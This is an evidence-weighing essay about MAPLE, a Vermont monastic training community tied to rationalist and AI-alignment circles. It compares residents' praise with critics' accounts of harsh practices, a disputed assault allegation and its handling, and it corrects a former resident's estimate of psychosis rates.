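Alex Flint, the alignment researcher, wrote about his year at the monastery in *Three enigmas at the heart of our reasoning*. The three enigmas are that empirical reasoning, mathematics and ethics each rest on something that can't be justified from within. For example, experience shows that some methods have worked so far, but it can't show that they will keep working without the assumption that the future resembles the past. Flint thinks doubts about these ways of reasoning linger in people's minds and weaken their confidence in their work, though he doesn't want anyone to abandon them. He told a reader that he wanted to help reduce existential risk and had to use reasoning to do it, so he needed to know which aspects of his reasoning he could trust.

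Flint thinks people can face such doubts properly only in a place that will look after them if their world stops making sense. Severe crises of this kind were acceptable at the monastery, and howls of despair came from the interview room. The leaders had struggled deeply themselves, so a student's crisis did not easily unsettle them. He also found the schedule useful during a crisis, because residents had repeated the same simple day so many times that they could carry on with it while deeply confused. He believes monasteries are rigid so that a whole group can go through crises without falling apart.

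Flint regretted not finishing the task in his year there, and hoped to build a community where people could research humanity's long-term future in the same kind of safety. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that he had cried a lot while writing it, and that the best way to test its claims was to work with "a highly realized spiritual teacher". Like Lee's invitation to a sceptic to come to Vermont, this test has the drawback that a person must commit to the training before they can find out whether it deserves the commitment.

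Some of Flint's readers did not need the remedy. One said these questions had never bothered them. Another had made peace with them long before by accepting that everything is open to doubt and noticing that some things are much easier to doubt than others. So the essay's argument applies best to people like Flint, who found it hard to work with full conviction until he had spent substantial time on the problem.

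A former participant called its claim about safety "laughable at best" and cited more than a dozen people who had left in a traumatic state. Flint answered that he had felt safe there in a way he didn't think he ever had before, and acknowledged that others had left feeling very hurt. He wrote that it is sometimes good to push through doubt and pain and sometimes better to listen to them. He didn't explain how to tell which applies, which a student in crisis would badly need to know.

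A resident who signed as Sky had no such reservations. In *What is MAPLE to me?*, a letter from around 2022, Sky calls the monastery a refuge and describes friends they could trust with their deepest vulnerability. Sky knew that some people called Forall's teaching aggressive, arrogant or even totalitarian, but valued being goaded on when they wanted to squirm away, and felt afterwards that Forall had known what he was doing. A student of a good, demanding teacher would write this, but so might one who had come to depend on a bad teacher. Sky mentions no connection to the rationalists or EA.

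Another person who had trained with Forall wrote in a forum comment that their life and relationships were better for it. But they thought they had been able to benefit because they were sceptical of authority, were used to doing things their own way, and had plenty of friends and mentors elsewhere. They believed the training could transform certain people, but that MAPLE had failed throughout its history to select for them. MAPLE's preference for applicants who are desperate to awaken supports this, because someone that desperate might not ignore a teacher's bad advice.

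Visitors have said much less than residents about what they gained. The only evidence that Abram Demski and Qiaochu Yuan viewed MAPLE favourably is Sabien's uncertain recollection. The former AI fellow who commented on *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* mainly gained ideas, which the fellow found very interesting and unlike other approaches to AI alignment.

### What other people confirm

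Only people with no reason to flatter MAPLE can provide independent support for these accounts. The stories on its blog, MAPLE Tales, provide little because, according to Hubbard, residents write them in scheduled sessions and Forall approves them before publication.

Improved habits have the best support, much of it from Hubbard, who is otherwise critical. He writes that many residents became more focused, physically healthier, and better able to do chores "without internal resistance". The infrastructure post describes something very similar about getting up and exercising, and the friend who went to bed on time is a smaller piece of evidence. But all of these accounts describe people while they were living by the schedule, so they don't show whether the reader who expected to lose the habits after leaving was right.

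The evidence for the friendships is also good. Hubbard made lifelong friends at MAPLE and saw residents become more attuned to one another. Herschel, who is also critical, says most of the people he would have to write about are still his friends. These friendships lasted after people left or disagreed, although Hubbard adds that MAPLE shuns people who leave with concerns.

Hubbard also confirms that he and many others had profound spiritual experiences. His account makes it more likely that the training reliably produces such experiences, but it can't show that what people seem to realise during them is true. Some of the milder benefits may not require a monastery. Kevin Fischer recalled on Facebook that he once told Forall at a party that fifteen minutes of meditation a day is good for everyone, but that doing much more indefinitely is complicated and sometimes harmful. Forall agreed, and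 said he provided for long-term practice because there was a market for it. A newer resident described Forall's position more charitably, saying that short sessions help people relax and focus at little risk, while longer practice is riskier but probably necessary for awakening.

The claim that training makes people more useful to others has the least evidence. Sky saw guests and trainees leave with new courage to be of service but did not say what any of them went on to do. Flint's grant paid for research unrelated to the training, so it does not support the claim. Herschel judged that most members leave about as badly off as they arrived, "maybe a bit better". He had plenty of time at MAPLE to look for "micro-saints", and thought it was producing too few for him to trust it to train a group that could make a difference.

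## Criticism on the forums and how far the accounts can be trusted

The first detailed complaint came from Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a guest who visited MAPLE around the autumn of 2018 and published *Me and Monastic Academy* in April 2020. Despite the Care person's assurance, she got too little sleep, ate food that suited her badly, and faced freezing conditions that nobody had warned her about. She was too miserable to make any emotional or intellectual progress. After she complained, MAPLE changed enough to make the rest of the visit tolerable. She regretted going, though she enjoyed the Circling and did not blame MAPLE for the chores she disliked, since it had been open about them.

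Van Nostrand's main criticism was that MAPLE deliberately gave people jobs they were bad at so that they would grow, yet expected guests to trust and defer to them as if they were competent. She thought nothing she could have said beforehand would have made the Care person turn her away. If she was right, the assurance was no evidence that the visit would suit her.

Renshin Lee later replied on LessWrong that Van Nostrand had come during an ordinary working week, not a formal retreat, and that MAPLE does not expect guests to meditate all day in those weeks. Lee blamed the misunderstanding on the person on the phone, describing them as one of MAPLE's handful of "jock hippies", who are at ease in their bodies and believe things generally turn out all right. According to Lee, this person had failed to understand how a typical rationalist experiences the world. Lee also asked what would put things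 right.

Van Nostrand agreed that it had not been a formal retreat but rejected most of the rest. She said the visitors had followed the residents' schedule until they complained, that it left at most six and a half hours for sleep, and that people pressed her to keep to it. She also objected to the suggestion that she was unusual, since anyone handling enquiries should know that cold, hunger and short sleep are bad for some people. She is the better witness here, because Lee had not yet been to MAPLE when Van Nostrand visited and was describing how such weeks were meant to work.

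Another commenter defended the discomfort, arguing that a meditator who observes it with interest and stops expecting relief finds that the pain is no longer a problem. Van Nostrand accepted that this works for some people but called its failure modes "numerous and devastating". One is that a guest who follows the advice may stop reporting a problem that somebody ought to fix.

### The open letter about OAK

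Shekinah Alegra spent a month as an apprentice at OAK in late 2020. In her open letter of December 2021, she alleged that OAK's executive director had sexually assaulted her. She wrote that OAK had kept her out of meetings about it and pressed her to sign a letter calling the encounter consensual. She also described misleading recruitment, poorly trained leaders and unsafe retreats, and said she knew of roughly twenty to twenty-five other reports of negligence or abuse.

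The former director replied some months later in *Gracefully correcting uncalibrated shame*. He denied the assault but acknowledged breaking a monastic agreement not to become romantically or sexually involved with anyone in the organisation, and said he had stepped down over it. He also denied a cover-up, saying that Forall told the leadership and the board the next day, the whole community within about a week and donors within about two, and described the episode in the next quarterly report. He wrote that the letter was meant to clarify the relationship and that Alegra had been free to refuse. One reader with no connection to any of them at first criticised only the way he argued, but concluded after rereading both sides that Alegra was right about the assault and the cover-up. The former director again denied the assault.

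Kyle Hubbard's 2026 letter is useful evidence on the question of a cover-up because he had flown from Vermont to help manage the aftermath. He says the account that circulated in the community described a consensual relationship that broke the rules. Alegra emailed the leadership in May 2021 with concerns about consent and a cover-up, but to his knowledge ordinary members did not learn of those concerns until she went public. If so, the director's timeline could be accurate and Alegra's complaint still legitimate, since MAPLE promptly disclosed a breach of its rules but not her allegation.

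Hubbard also admits getting Alegra to sign a five-page liability waiver without reading it, following a plan made with guidance by phone from OAK's leadership and Forall. He had no obvious reason to invent something that reflects so badly on him, and Alegra reviewed the passage. He did not witness the encounter, but he believes her account of it.

According to Hubbard, the community largely dismissed the letter's other concerns by saying Alegra's supporters were unsuited to Forall's aggressive teaching. Alegra had never trained under Forall. In January 2022 Forall asked a resident trained as a therapist to interview former trainees. The resident spoke to eleven and reported powerful retreats and close friendships, but also panic attacks, hospital visits and leaders who treated criticism as the critic's psychological projection. The resident proposed exit interviews and an accountability board.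 Hubbard says Forall never replied to the resident and told the community months later that the report "lacked clarity".

### A critic of the critics

In 2025, Herschel criticised both MAPLE and its critics in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*. He thought MAPLE traumatises nearly all its members at least a little, and sometimes "a fair bit". He added that most arrive already traumatised and that the same is true of monasteries generally, Rinzai ones in particular. He also thought MAPLE made dissent hard to sustain, because people there acted as if any virtuous person would obviously share its conclusions. He did not think the project was working, because it had produced so few exceptional people.

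He didn't say how he estimated the harm, and "at least a little" could mean anything from a bad month to a lasting injury. But he had lived there for two years and knew many former residents.

His complaint that critics appealed to secular taste has some merit, since being alarmed by old monastic techniques does not show that they do more harm than good. But Herschel admitted that he had not engaged with MAPLE on its own terms either, and that doing so might take a lifetime.

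One reader, who knew of MAPLE only from the post, could not see what the critics had done wrong. As the reader understood it, Herschel was describing dangerous techniques that traumatised people for the sake of a plan that would fail even if the techniques worked. Herschel's complaint does apply to the critics' reasons, but he judged MAPLE largely by its own aims and reached a conclusion close to theirs.

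### Hubbard's letter and the 2023 departures

Hubbard's letter of July 2026 is by far the most detailed criticism. In three and a half years at MAPLE he attended twenty-six retreats, plus two solitary ones of 39 and 77 days. He argues that MAPLE is a high-control group, a term critics use instead of "cult" for a group that regulates its members' behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions. He takes those four categories from Steven Hassan, a counsellor and former Unification Church member who has spent decades helping people leave such groups.

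Hubbard concedes that short nights, unpaid work and a dress code are also normal at other strict monasteries. But he had visited four others and found none that combined these with the rest of what he saw at MAPLE. Forall mocked a request for more sleep in front of the community. MAPLE often took seeing a therapist as a sign of untrustworthiness. Forall told residents, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator." When one exhausted resident's head nodded during a talk, Forall ordered everyone to look at his face for the remaining ninety minutes. Whenever anyone looked away, which happened about twenty times, he made the whole room stand up and sit down. Since Hubbard left, MAPLE has installed a microphone that records students' private interviews with Forall. MAPLE says students now receive the recordings automatically and don't need to bring their own device.

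Hubbard's account of one episode rests partly on a recording. In October 2020 Forall taught a three-day retreat at OAK for five young professionals, most of them new to meditation. He told them that they were part of a machine destroying life on earth and should be ashamed of it. His talk on the last day lasted three hours and was, Hubbard says, all praise and love. Hubbard remembers a director explaining a year later that Forall was planning another retreat for newcomers and would deliberately put the harshness before the praise again. The harshness can be checked against the recording, but the claim about intent depends on Hubbard's memory. About half the quotations in his letter come from recordings or documents that he links, and the rest from memory.

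The conflict inside MAPLE reached a crisis in 2023. A former resident compiled a fifty-page report with testimony from more than a dozen former members and sent it to the board. Two board members resigned, and two of Forall's former students replaced them. In September Hubbard left with the executive director and several others. He writes in one place that seven people left, including him, and in another that he left with seven others. According to Hubbard, Forall told those who stayed that the people who had left served the god of humanism and lacked integrity.

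Hubbard still calls going to MAPLE the best decision he ever made, and leaving the second best.

Hubbard could write the letter only because other people paid for it. Ben Pace, Oliver Habryka, Will Petillo and an anonymous supporter covered his basic expenses during months of full-time work, and Eli Tyre and another donor gave smaller sums. Hubbard says his view of MAPLE was fixed long before he received the money, which is plausible because he had left in 2023 after losing faith. But Pace also read many drafts, so he may have influenced the letter's emphasis. The funding also affected which story readers heard at length, since a former resident with milder complaints, or none, would have struggled to find anyone to pay for months of writing.

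Herschel replied that the factual claims seemed broadly true as far as he knew, although many details were new to him and he disagreed with some of the tone and implications. He objected to the framework, arguing that anyone applying models of high-control groups would condemn MAPLE's behaviour even if it were appropriate, so using them assumes the conclusion. A reader answered that one could use the same argument to defend Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves together in 1997.

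Herschel is right that Hassan's headings measure control, not whether that control is justified, since military training would also score highly. Much of Hubbard's evidence doesn't depend on the headings, though. If MAPLE injures its trainees, ignores the reports it commissions and has shrunk from 35 residents to about ten, it is failing at its own mission.

### MAPLE's side

Hubbard invited Forall, or someone formally representing MAPLE, to respond. He also published questions to the board about its use of confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements and about conflicts of interest, since a board member is married to the executive director. In a video that MAPLE uploaded, a longstanding member blamed the criticism on self-sabotage by troubled young people and on "biting the hand that feeds you". Hubbard also reports that after a New Yorker journalist visited, members expected a hostile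 article and published a newsletter portraying the journalist as an evangelist for mainstream culture.

The fullest defence came in November 2026 from Goldenberg, who called the harsh criticisms "spurious or confused". Goldenberg planned to leave within a few months, needed nothing further from MAPLE, and thought publishing something so controversial might damage future job prospects. These are good reasons to think the defence was sincere. But Goldenberg asks readers not to skip ahead to the answers to Hubbard, because those answers rest on earlier arguments that a bias in the human mind perpetuates existential risk and that monastic training can correct it. Those arguments could affect whether harsh training is justified, but they don't help establish whether Forall mocked people for wanting sleep or how many people left in 2023.

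### Who writes, and when

Hubbard's 2026 letter is signed "Sky", and so is *What is MAPLE to me?*, a letter from around 2022 that called the monastery a refuge and expressed trust that Forall knew what he was doing. Both the earlier letter and a January 2022 email that Hubbard sent to MAPLE's board, and now regrets, say that people called Forall's teaching aggressive, arrogant and totalitarian. Sky is therefore almost certainly Hubbard. If so, one of the warmest accounts of MAPLE comes from its most thorough critic, and Hubbard's confirmation of the friendships Sky described is not independent corroboration.

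He wrote the 2022 email within hours of finishing a retreat at which Forall had threatened to abandon the community. Forall had also said, in Hubbard's paraphrase, that students could show their support for a teacher by stating it publicly. During those years, newcomers sometimes asked Hubbard whether they could trust the place, and he said yes. He seems to have meant it, which is a reason to be careful even with honest insiders' assurances.

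His later view was influenced too, by Hassan's book, which was the first he read after leaving and gave him words for his experience that he had lacked. A framework like that can help people recognise mistreatment, but it can also lead them to reinterpret ambiguous memories. Still, the two versions agree on a good deal. In 2022 Hubbard already knew that people found Forall aggressive, and in 2026 he still thought Forall had helped many people. He mainly changed his mind about whether the harshness was good for them.

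Similarly, the infrastructure post and the EA organiser's thanks came from people living at MAPLE, while Alegra and Hubbard published their criticisms after they had left. People whom the training suits are more likely to stay, and the ten or so still there in 2026 had stayed through several waves of departures. Distressed former residents seek Hubbard out, and more did so while he was writing, so his contacts cannot show how common distress is among the hundreds who have passed through.

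Many people who could write about MAPLE do not. Van Nostrand waited a year and a half because the monk who had stood up for her said he was afraid she would write an angry post. She eventually warned him that she was publishing but did not let him read the post first. Herschel found it hard to write about MAPLE without smearing his friends, and other former residents told him that it was complicated. Hubbard knows people too frightened to voice concerns even in private. Goldenberg's worry about job prospects suggests that praising MAPLE on LessWrong is risky too. Since people have reasons to withhold both criticism and praise, readers can't infer much about how most former trainees fared from their silence.

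The pressure is clearest in the MAPLE Tales, the stories about Forall that he approves before publication. According to Hubbard, there are 167 of them, residents read them aloud to the community, and Forall edits them himself. In two tales from 2024, a resident remarks that a large number of people have left, Forall replies that it was only one or two, and the resident realises that Forall is right. In the second tale, the figure covers only those who left "due to these events", so it may exclude some departures, but it is still hard to reconcile with the departure of a group of seven or eight that included the executive director.

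The tales are, however, good evidence of what Forall is willing to have published about himself. One quotes him telling students that once they begin the training, "you either achieve your aim, or die." He approved that text, so the quotation does not depend on a critic's memory.

### Five cases of psychosis

Hubbard's most alarming figure is his estimate that 14 per cent of residents had psychosis. He knows of about five residents who he believes had some form of it over roughly five years, during their training or afterwards. Two of them needed involuntary hospitalisation. He divides the five by about thirty-five residents and compares the result with a lifetime rate of about 3 per cent among American adults.

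The division is wrong because thirty-five is the number of people living at MAPLE at one time, while the cases come from everyone who passed through. Hubbard does not give that total. The rate would be 5 per cent if the total was 100 and 2.5 per cent if it was 200. It is also wrong to call these rates unremarkable next to 3 per cent, because that is a lifetime rate, which adds up the risk over decades, and these cases arose within a few years.

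Counting years of residence is a better method. Thirty-five people over five years make 175 person-years, and five cases in 175 person-years is about 2.9 per cent a year. Population studies generally put the share of young adults who have a first psychotic episode in any one year below one in a thousand. At that rate, 175 person-years would produce fewer than 0.2 cases. Correcting the arithmetic therefore lowers Hubbard's percentage but increases the apparent excess.

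The estimate is still fragile. Hubbard identified the cases himself, whereas population studies usually count diagnoses. If only the two hospitalised residents count, the rate falls to about 1.1 per cent a year. Some cases also began after the person had left, so the calculation should include time after departure. If 150 former trainees contributed two years each, the total would rise to 475 person-years, and the two hospitalised cases would come to about 0.4 per cent a year. That is still several times the expected rate, but with only two cases the difference could be due to chance. Other errors make the estimate too low. Thirty-five was MAPLE's peak, so the true number of person-years in residence was probably lower, and Hubbard is sure there were episodes he never heard about.

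Even a well-established excess would not show that MAPLE caused it. People who arrive traumatised and desperate to awaken may be at higher risk wherever they go, and long silent retreats may be dangerous for some of them under any teacher. A fair comparison would need people of similar age and history who did equally long retreats elsewhere. The number of people who trained at MAPLE in those five years should be easier to find, since MAPLE has had a resident in charge of admissions.
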